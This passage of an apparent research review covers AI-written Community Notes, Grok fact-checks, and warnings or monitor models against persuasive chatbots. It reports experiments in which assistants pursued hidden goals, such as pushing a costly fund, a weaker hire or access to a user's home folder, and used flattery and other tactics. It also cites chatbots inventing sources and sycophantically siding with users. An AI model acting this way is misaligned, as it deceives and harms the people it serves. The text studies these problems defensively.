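Even so, X displayed only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes. Each revision counts as a separate note, which lowers the percentage, but at most about 3 per cent of the posts with collaborative notes had one displayed. The main problem seems to be too few ratings. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so a revision loses much of the approval that the earlier version had built up.

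The rate may also be low because the posts are harder to write notes for. On 76.5 per cent of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. This makes the few successes more valuable, but volunteers might still do more good by rating finished notes than by improving drafts that rarely appear.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and an answer usually appears within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Community Notes has never checked posts on nearly that scale.

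Wack and Warren compared the two systems on a sample of posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Of the 29,294 posts, 15.6 per cent had a note of any kind by October and 3.3 per cent had one on display. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. It called about 9,250 of the posts false, and at most about one in ten of those had a displayed note.

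Grok also told people when a post they doubted was true, which no displayed note can do. It rated as true 51.4 per cent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. If those verdicts are roughly right, about half of the doubts people bring to Grok are misplaced, and a system that only flags falsehoods cannot correct them.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other, and they agree with Grok nearly as often as they agree among themselves. In an early version of their work, Renault and colleagues compared verdicts on 100 posts. Grok matched the human checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, significantly less than the 64.0 per cent agreement among the checkers. A later version, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and three hired professionals, who agreed with Grok-3 57.9 per cent of the time and with each other 59.3 per cent of the time.

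However, the mistakes can differ even when rates of agreement are similar. Two human checkers may disagree over whether a post is false or merely misleading, while a chatbot may miss that a photograph is fake. On 13.6 per cent of the posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, one chatbot said true and the other said false. The Grok-3 result is also too old to show how well the current model checks posts.

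Readers often have little basis for judging a chatbot's reply. Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. By contrast, every AI-written Community Note in R Street Institute's data had at least one link. When Grok does cite a source, it may be relying on human fact-checkers. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated images during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, but at other times it answered correctly by citing organisations such as Factnameh.

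A reply also reaches fewer people than a note. X places a displayed note directly beneath the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it, while Grok's answer appears among the replies. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 169,137 exchanges which found that Grok's answers often have small audiences. People who read one may well change their minds, since Renault and colleagues found effects on belief comparable to those of professional fact-checks. Grok is therefore better at helping the person who asked than at slowing the post's spread.

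### Whether chatbots crowd out human notes

If people can get an answer from Grok in seconds, they have less reason to request or write a note. Economists call this crowding out. To test for it, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend from the three months before Grok arrived on X and compared it with the next three months. According to Indicator, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly lower than projected.

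This is suggestive evidence, but a projected trend can't separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed around the same time. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop and did not claim that Grok caused it. Community Notes also had problems of its own. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that human contributions to displayed notes are far below their peak. It points out that a small share of contributors write most of the notes, that some stop contributing, and that X can no longer compensate by opening the programme to more users because all of them are already eligible.

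R Street Institute found that human note-writing held steady at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI writers' share grew from almost nothing to an eighth of all notes. This suggests that AI note writers did not immediately drive volunteers away. The finding is consistent with Zhou and Hou, because the steady period began months after Grok's arrival, when much of any decline would already have happened.

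Later data are harder to interpret. In June 2026, 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. But some of these posts might never have attracted a volunteer, and on others the AI may have posted a note before a volunteer did. The Community Writer had the earliest surviving note on 60 per cent of the posts where it competed with another writer, and people whose notes keep coming second may eventually stop writing them.

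A fall in human writing could leave some posts without notes, because 30 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. Li and colleagues expect people to be better than AI at covering breaking news and specialist subjects. They also worry that volunteers who stop writing notes might stop rating them too, which would be worse because no note can appear without raters.

Grok and Community Notes overlap less than the idea of crowding out implies. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 11.2 per cent of the posts that users asked Grok about attracted any request for a note. X now treats a question to Grok as a sign that a post may need a note and passes such posts to AI note writers. A question that might once have replaced a note can therefore help to produce one, though AI will probably write it.

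### How much a note slows a post down

The best available estimate of how notes affect a post's spread comes from 2023, before AI wrote any of them. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,074 posts with proposed notes, 6,753 of which eventually displayed one. They compared each post that displayed a note with a combination of posts that never did, weighted so that reposts, likes, replies and views had grown in the same way until the note appeared. The difference afterwards is the note's estimated effect.

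In the 48 hours after they appeared, notes reduced new reposts by 45.7 per cent, new likes by 43.5 per cent, new replies by 22.9 per cent and new views by 14.0 per cent. People were much less willing to pass on a post with a note, but most of those who would have seen it still did. The comparison can't rule out that posts with displayed notes differed in some other way, such as being more clearly false. A check that treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier found no effect in that hour, as expected if the method works.

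The reductions over the whole life of a post were much smaller, at 11.4 per cent for reposts and 13.0 per cent for likes, because half of the notes appeared more than 23 hours after the post.

| Age of the post when the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 hours | 49.4% | 24.7% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.4% | 4.2% |
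| Over 47 hours | 1.5% | 0.03% |

These figures imply that the average note arrived after about three quarters of the reposts had been made. If a note cuts later reposts by 45.7 per cent and total reposts by 11.4 per cent, later reposts must have been about a quarter of the total (11.4 ÷ 45.7). Even notes in the fastest group arrived after about half of the reposts.

AI has probably shortened the delay since then because it can write notes faster, but the notes must still wait for human ratings. In June 2026, a typical post reached the widest list that X gives to AI writers about three hours after publication, and the narrowest list after about ten. R Street Institute found that raters then took a median of six hours to reach a decision, with no clear difference between AI and human notes. Adding these delays suggests that a typical AI note might appear 9 to 16 hours after the post, which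 is faster than in 2023 but still late for a post that spreads in an afternoon.

Notes also lead some people to delete their own posts. Research described by the University of Rochester found that people were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only contributors could see the note. Miller and colleagues cite another study, by Chuai and colleagues, in which notes roughly doubled the odds of deletion and reduced spread by 62 per cent on average. Slaughter and colleagues' estimates cover only posts that stayed up, so they may understate the effect of notes.

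### Comparing a note with removal

Removing a post prevents all its later reposts, while adding a note prevents about 46% of them. The comparison depends on when each happens. If *s* is the share of a post's eventual reposts that people have already made when the platform acts, removal prevents 1 − *s* of the total and a note prevents 0.46 × (1 − *s*).

| Share of reposts already made (*s*) | Prevented by a note | Prevented by removal |
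|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 × 0.7 = 32% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.46 × 0.2 = 9% | 20% |

Removal prevents a little over twice as many reposts as a note added at the same point. But an early note prevents more than a late removal. To do better than a note at *s* = 0.3, the platform would have to remove the post before about 68 per cent of the reposts had happened. The average note in 2023 came at roughly *s* = 0.75, close to the lower row. Using 0.46 throughout also overstates the effect of late notes, since those that took over two days had almost no effect on later reposts.

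Removal can be faster than a note because it doesn't have to wait for agreement between volunteers who usually disagree. A company can act as soon as an employee or a classifier reaches a decision. However, a quick decision is more likely to be wrong, and the post keeps spreading during a careful review.

Platforms can combine the two approaches. In 2022, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated measures against viral misinformation, such as removing posts, slowing their spread, encouraging users to share more carefully and banning accounts. They used 10.5 million tweets about false claims during the 2020 US election and a model inspired by the study of infectious diseases. They concluded that common measures were unlikely to work well alone but could substantially reduce misinformation when combined.

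The calculation above shows one reason why. If a platform limited a post's spread while volunteers rated a note, so that the note arrived at *s* = 0.5 instead of 0.75, the note would prevent 23 per cent of reposts instead of 11.5 per cent. But this would also slow true posts. If the platform slowed every post that users asked Grok to check, about half of them might be accurate.

Removing an account also stops posts that the person has not yet written. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suddenly removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the results in 2024 with a panel of more than 500,000 active users. The removed users and people who had followed them spread less misinformation, and many other users who had spread misinformation left the platform.

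McCabe and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall was due to the removals, because the attack and its aftermath changed what everyone was posting about. Their data come from one platform, so they also could not tell whether the removed users went on spreading the same claims elsewhere. Twitter has since become X, with a different owner and rules, so the episode is weaker evidence of what X would do now than of what mass removal can do.

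### What the calculation leaves out

Repost counts don't measure the effect on people who still see the post. A note reduces later views by only 14 per cent, so most of the later audience still sees the false claim, but with a correction attached. Removal keeps the post from those people but gives them no correction, and they may see the same claim elsewhere without one. People who saw the post before the platform acted may get no correction in either case.

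The calculation also assumes that the platform acts. At most one in ten of the posts that Grok called false displayed a note, so adding notes to more of them could do more good than making each note slightly more effective. A removal system would also miss some false posts, and other users can upload copies of those it removes.

Above all, the calculation counts every prevented repost as a gain, which is correct only if the post was false. Suppose a platform acts on 1,000 posts when *s* is 0.3, and 100 of them are true. Removing those 100 posts prevents 70 per cent of their reposts, and nobody can read them any longer. Attaching mistaken notes to them prevents 32 per cent of their reposts and, if views build up at the same rate as reposts, only about 10 per cent of their views (0.14 × 0.7).

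The number of true posts a platform would remove depends on who decides and how quickly. Three professionals with time to research a post agreed on a verdict only about 59 per cent of the time, so even careful reviewers would remove many posts that another reviewer would leave up. If a platform removed only the clearest cases, it would leave up many of the misleading posts that notes are meant for.

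Requiring approval from people on both sides is a partial safeguard against inaccurate notes, but it also holds back accurate notes on divisive subjects when only one side supports them. The public can study these mistakes because X publishes the notes it doesn't display, along with their ratings. Removed posts leave no such record unless the platform chooses to keep and release one, so outsiders can't easily count how many removals were wrong.

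## Warnings given while an AI is persuading

A Community Note can work because everyone who opens a post sees the same words, so a stranger who spots a false claim can reply to it there. In a chatbot conversation, only the user sees the claim, so no third party can reply. The company that runs a chatbot can usually read its logs, and large developers do look for misuse, so Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it calls the privacy of these conversations especially troubling because nobody monitors or audits them. But the company or one of its customers may be the one doing the persuading.

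A correction therefore has to reach the user during the conversation or just before it. Researchers have tested several kinds of warning, from labeling the other party as an AI to having a second AI read along and comment.

### Labels that only say "AI"

An AI label tells people where a message came from but, unlike a fact-checker's label, doesn't try to tell them whether it is true. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it,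 but it changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way.

Earlier studies had looked more promising. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. In another, people thought an AI author was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. People can evidently think less of a source and still be persuaded by it, so a study of labels has to measure opinions before and after people read the arguments, as Gallegos and colleagues did.

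A label might matter more in a live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, days before the EU's duty to disclose chatbots took effect. All participants talked with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive in the *Science* experiments. One group saw no label, and another saw an "AI-generated" label in the EU's design before the chat and a banner throughout. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, and the results rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

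Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label made no difference because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew this, and 29.5 per cent of the unlabelled group misremembered seeing a label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the label also made no difference in Gallegos and colleagues' study, where only 31 per cent of the unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message. Most people don't seem to find an argument less persuasive because it came from an AI. Bengio and colleagues had already concluded in February 2026 that labelling had not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

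### Saying what the AI is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the label and was also told which policy the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it would conceal its aim. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as far. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 against 3.0) and reported arguing back more. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it. An honest public health campaign that disclosed its aims might lose influence and goodwill in the same way, while a dishonest one could lie about its aims unless someone checked.

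A much vaguer warning may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a short paragraph to warn people before the conversation that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political opinions by about 48 per cent, without significantly reducing general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

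The 48 per cent is an average of percentages from topics on which the AI's effect varied widely. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead, the warnings removed 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. They did not test whether the warning also makes people resist an accurate AI. In *Just the Facts*, debunking worked nearly as well when people were told that the AI would try to change their minds, but they were not warned that it might mislead them.

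Warnings seem to do little to reduce the influence of a flattering chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version adding that this harms relationships and wellbeing. Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective, but neither made them reliably less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels offer "a false sense of protection".

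The difference may arise because a political persuader usually argues against what people think, so a warning gives them grounds to keep their opinion. A flatterer tells people what they would like to believe, and heeding the warning means giving that up. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked differently on supporters and opponents of a policy. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also had no even-handed chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much influence a label could have removed.

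Users warned in advance also have to work out which replies to distrust. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products while hiding this, and fewer than one in ten could identify the products it had promoted.

### A second AI that reads along

An advisory model provides the third party that a private conversation lacks. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, used an off-the-shelf model for this without training it specially. Each turn of the conversation has three steps:

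1. The assistant writes to the user.
2. The advisory model reads the conversation so far, but not the assistant's private reasoning. It then either sends the user a short private note or stays silent.
3. The user reads any note and replies to the assistant.

The assistant never sees the notes, and the user makes the final decision.

In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal that conflicted with the user's interests. In the other two it was honest. The hidden goal succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without an advisory model and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The table gives the reduction for each decision.

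| Decision | What the hidden goal favoured | Fall in its success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 |
| Which files a coding assistant may use | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 |
| Which strategy to present to a board | A bold plan with a probably worse payoff | 38 |
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |

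The hiring result could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Users also rated the advisory model 3.9 out of 5 for trust.

When the assistant was honest, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with the advisory model than without it. If the groups with and without the model were equal in size, each made about 120 decisions with an honest assistant, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The true drop could therefore be zero, or about twice the measured one.

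The notes about investments show how a false alarm can arise. In one conversation, a dishonest broker kept pushing the Harbor fund, and the advisory model rightly recommended staying with Anchor, which had the better expected return. In another, an honest broker recommended Anchor, and the advisory model flagged the broker for "consistently emphasizing Anchor". Both brokers were persistent, but persistence is only a problem when the advice is bad. Some users already wanted to avoid the worst outcome, and the advisory model reinforced that preference by flagging the honest broker's interest in expected returns as suspicious.

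The advisory model made a similar mistake in hiring, where it often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. One note warned a user that the assistant had raised doubts about a candidate just after the user had expressed a preference, which a good adviser might also do. False warnings did less harm in the other two decisions. Users who received one about file access usually offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file, and the task could often continue. In the board decision, people with an honest assistant chose the better plan more often when the advisory model was present.

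### Weaker advisory models

An advisory model doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors to be useful. In the experiment with people, Gemini 2.5 Flash monitored the newer and stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated 14 kinds of decision, with AI models in place of users. The manipulative assistant achieved its hidden goal 34.7 per cent of the time without an advisory model, 13.5 per cent with one no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the assistant. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding even the weaker advisory model.

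This matters for privacy as well as cost, because a small model could run on the user's own device without sending a private conversation to another company. But the warnings reduced honest assistants' success more in the simulations than in the experiment with people. In the simulations, it fell by 14.8 points, compared with 22.3 points for manipulative assistants.

The simulated users followed the notes much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better for comparing advisory models than for predicting how well one would protect a person. They do suggest that explanations matter, because hidden goals succeeded 23 points less often when the notes included an explanation of the problem than when they included only a warning of risk. Nobody has yet made that comparison with people, who may have become more careful just because they had an advisory model.

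### DISARM and the tactics it discloses

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) went further and showed users which tactic a chatbot was using and why. They tested their interface, DISARM, with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to move all of them towards a harmful belief, and about half had DISARM to help them.

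After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupts with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (flattery, for example), how it may be affecting them, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label shows the share of replies that used a tactic and describes what a better assistant would have done.

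People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 instead of 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Their stated intention to follow its advice fell less than several of their ratings of its character.

A commercial version would probably protect people less, because it would have to detect the manipulation itself. DISARM took the tactic and the aim from the chatbot's own plan, which an outside tool could not see. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than expected by chance. The experiment also tested the whole interface at once, so some of the benefit may have come from the opening notice. Orchinik and Rand found that a general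 warning can help by itself.

### How users pushed back

DISARM did not suggest replies, so Smith and colleagues could see how people responded on their own. They classified all 1,927 messages from the people who had the interface, placing a few in more than one category.

| What the user did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% |
| Argued against the advice or asked for evidence | 28.4% |
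| Redirected the chatbot, for example by asking for alternatives | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% |

Even when the screen showed the chatbot's hidden aim, people disputed its claims roughly six times as often as they asked why it was making them. Those who resisted least moved furthest towards the harmful belief. The correlation was modest (0.28), and people who were already harder to persuade may have objected more, so it doesn't show that teaching people to argue back would protect them.

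The researchers worry most that DISARM could become a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings implicitly reassure users that it is safe to keep talking. Users who see the tactics labelled may feel in control and stay when closing the window would be safest. The experiment could not test this because it required everyone to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues recommend that such tools also offer clear ways to leave the conversation, such as starting a new one, switching to another assistant or consulting a source other than AI. They also want assistants to respond when users object, for example by presenting other perspectives, so that users don't have to keep defending themselves.

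### A warning system that had to detect manipulation itself

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested live warnings from a classifier that used only the text. Their 150 American participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with an assistant that used manipulation, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand, in 10 of its 28 replies. In one version, a cartoon dog barked when the classifier detected manipulation, and users could dismiss the warning. People followed the assistant's manipulative suggestions 53.7 per cent of the time with these warnings and 71.7 per cent without them. When the assistant recommended a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative, half of the people without warnings chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those with dismissable warnings.

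Another group had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. They followed 63.0 per cent of the suggestions, not reliably different from the share in either of the other groups. Making people stop and reflect had no clear benefit, and with only 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether it did harm. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply, although they could at any time. The warnings made no difference to this, so a warning can apparently change a decision without making people better at spotting manipulation.

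In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier missed about 1.3 of the 10 manipulative replies and raised about 4 false alarms over the other 18. Nearly a third of its alerts were therefore false, even though over a third of the replies were manipulative. At the same false-alarm rate, an honest assistant would set off about six alerts in 28 replies. The experiment had no honest assistant, so it didn't test how such alerts would affect people's decisions.

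### When most conversations are honest

In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, half of the conversations were manipulative. The share in everyday use is presumably much smaller, so false alarms matter more, as wrongful refusals do when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100,000 people each make one decision with an AI's help, that 1 per cent of the assistants have a hidden goal, and that an advisory model watches every conversation. The experiment's figures then give:

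- Bad decisions prevented: 1,000 × 0.350 = 350
- Good decisions lost: 99,000 × 0.086 = 8,514

The advisory model would spoil about 24 good decisions for every bad one it prevented. If *p* is the share of manipulative conversations, it would prevent as many bad decisions as it spoiled good ones when 0.350 × *p* = 0.086 × (1 − *p*). This gives a *p* of about 0.20, so it would do more good than harm only if more than about one conversation in five were manipulative.

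This calculation assumes that the experiment's average effects, including the uncertain figure of 8.6 points, would hold elsewhere. It also assumes that every conversation ends in a decision like those in the experiment, and that losing a good decision is as bad as making a manipulated one. The last assumption probably understates the advisory model's value. Someone who uploads one file instead of sharing a folder has lost very little, while someone who gives a dishonest broker their savings may have lost a great deal. But at 1 per cent, the advisory model would be worth having only if the average manipulated decision did over 24 times as much harm as the average lost one.

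Nobody knows how common hidden goals are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured a related problem in real chatbot conversations and found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of them. If hidden goals were equally rare, the advisory model would prevent about 27 bad decisions per 100,000 conversations but spoil nearly 8,600 good ones.

Better advisory models could change the result. To break even at 1 per cent, the loss in honest conversations would have to fall from 8.6 points to about 0.35. One simple step would be to show only high-risk notes. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, these were more than twice as common with manipulative assistants as with honest ones, while medium-risk notes were more common with honest assistants. This step should therefore remove many false alarms, but it would also miss some manipulation, and nobody has tested its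 effect on people.

Users could also turn on the advisory model only when the other side has a reason to manipulate them. More than one in five conversations with a broker's sales chatbot might well be manipulative, and a bad investment can be expensive. In conversations about recipes or homework, almost every warning would be a false alarm.

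## How AI counterspeech errs, manipulates and loses trust

An advisory model that wrongly flags an honest broker as untrustworthy can steer someone away from a good decision. If a chatbot disputes a true statement, it can persuade someone to give up a true belief, and it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. Even accurate counterspeech can fail if it persuades dishonestly or if people distrust whoever runs it.

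### Fact-checks by an early ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. They asked some people whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could click to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. ChatGPT was much better at recognising false headlines than true ones.

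| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

In one study, human fact-checks raised discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones, by 18.1 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, though the drop could be due to chance.

Some individual verdicts clearly did harm. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. People may have taken "unsure" as partial support, but with only two headlines, the rise could also reflect something peculiar to those headlines.

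A reader who knew ChatGPT's record could have taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true, since 13 of the 15 headlines with that verdict were. Participants did not know the record, and the ratio would be different in a feed where fewer than half of the headlines were true. The human fact-checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed, so a checker that only catches falsehoods misses much of the benefit.

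Making the fact-checks optional did not solve the problem. When ChatGPT correctly labelled a headline false, people who chose to open its fact-check were about 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not. This comparison wasn't randomised, and people may have opened fact-checks mainly for headlines they already found believable.

### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

ChatGPT 3.5 often replied that it had no information on whether an event had happened. Developers have since given chatbots access to the web, which made such replies less common but exposed chatbots to unreliable websites. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports that chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, nearly double the rate a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes the increase to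 chatbots no longer declining to answer and treating unreliable websites as credible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots answered all of NewsGuard's prompts that year.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test with more encouraging results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

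On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it mention that it could find no official confirmation, so someone who read just the opening would have been misinformed.

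The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also counted how often AI answers and ordinary search results failed to challenge a false story at all. Chatbots failed least often, followed by ordinary search results and then AI summaries.

This comparison favored search engines, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link avoided uncritically repeating the false story, although a user might have clicked on a different one. The finding that chatbots did better than ordinary search is therefore more convincing than the finding that the summaries did worse.

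The test was small, however. A 75 per cent debunking rate on 30 questions would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the results are a poor guide to which chatbot is best. The test also used different claims and questions from NewsGuard's 2025 test, so it is hard to tell how much chatbots have improved.

A chatbot's accuracy also depends on what other people have published. Morgan Wack, who also studied Grok's answers on X, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Chatbots are therefore most likely to err in the first hours of a false story, before anyone has checked it. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers, so chatbots could become less accurate if they drew readers and money away from fact-checkers.

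After NPR shared its results, Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions, and Google said that some of its responses had been updated. Such fixes help with questions someone has tested, but not with new false stories. As a more general remedy, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends that users ask a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, which usually produces a better answer.

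### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A chatbot that can't find a reliable answer should admit it, but models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and calculates a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all answers that were not fully correct. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know, not how often it is wrong overall. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

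OpenAI's models guessed far more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test, so are not strictly comparable with Google's, but the difference is very large.

Suppose that two chatbots each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 51 per cent of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives about 20 wrong answers, while a second with a rate of 4 per cent gives one or two. The second would be much safer as a fact-checker, even though both give the same number of correct answers. A chatbot that searches the web relies less on recall, but it still has to decide when the evidence it has found is too thin to support an answer.

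Admitting ignorance may also mislead people if they take an uncertain verdict as a sign that a false headline could be true. More informative wording might help, such as "No reliable outlet has reported this" instead of "I have no information", but DeVerna and colleagues did not compare different wordings.

### Friendly answers that are wrong

Readers can catch some mistakes themselves, but a friendly tone may make them less likely to. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Participants chose a question from a list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot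 was more conversational.

In *Just the Facts*, debunking depended mostly on evidence and reasoning, but the participants were defending a theory they already believed. Tone may matter more to someone with no settled opinion about a remedy, who has less to test an answer against. The outcomes also differed, as Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the information after a single question, while *Just the Facts* measured how far a conversation changed an existing belief.

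They also tested a remedy. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported it, which was optional for some, while the rest had to click it to continue. Only people who clicked the button trusted the chatbot less. Nearly half of participants used the check when it was available.

The people who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with. The required button avoids this problem, but McVerry combines the results for the two kinds of button, so it isn't clear how much the required button helped. A required check may also become a formality once people have seen it many times.

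### Generic replies to conspiracy claims and hate

An accurate reply can still be useless if it is too generic. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) had GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral answer comments about conspiracy theories using strategies from psychological research. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial, and they focused too much on acknowledging people's fears. The models also frequently invented facts, sources or figures.

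In the 2024 debunking experiments, by contrast, a fact-checker rated nearly all of the AI's claims true. The models and tasks differed, but it probably also helped that participants had explained why they believed their theory. A short comment on social media gives a model much less to answer, so it may offer sympathy and general advice instead.

Hate speech is an even worse fit for fact-based debunking, because it often contains no factual claim to correct. The person replying may want the author to stop, or want to support the target and show bystanders that others object. Mill's *On Liberty* offers little help here because it defends the value of arguing over opinions, and an insult can do harm even if no one believes it.

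The review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) found some evidence that counterspeech reduces further hate and makes targets and bystanders feel more empowered, but other studies found that it encouraged more hate. The results depended on who replied, whom the hate targeted, which strategy the reply used and how researchers measured success. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that some studies found machine-written counterspeech less persuasive than counterspeech written by people.

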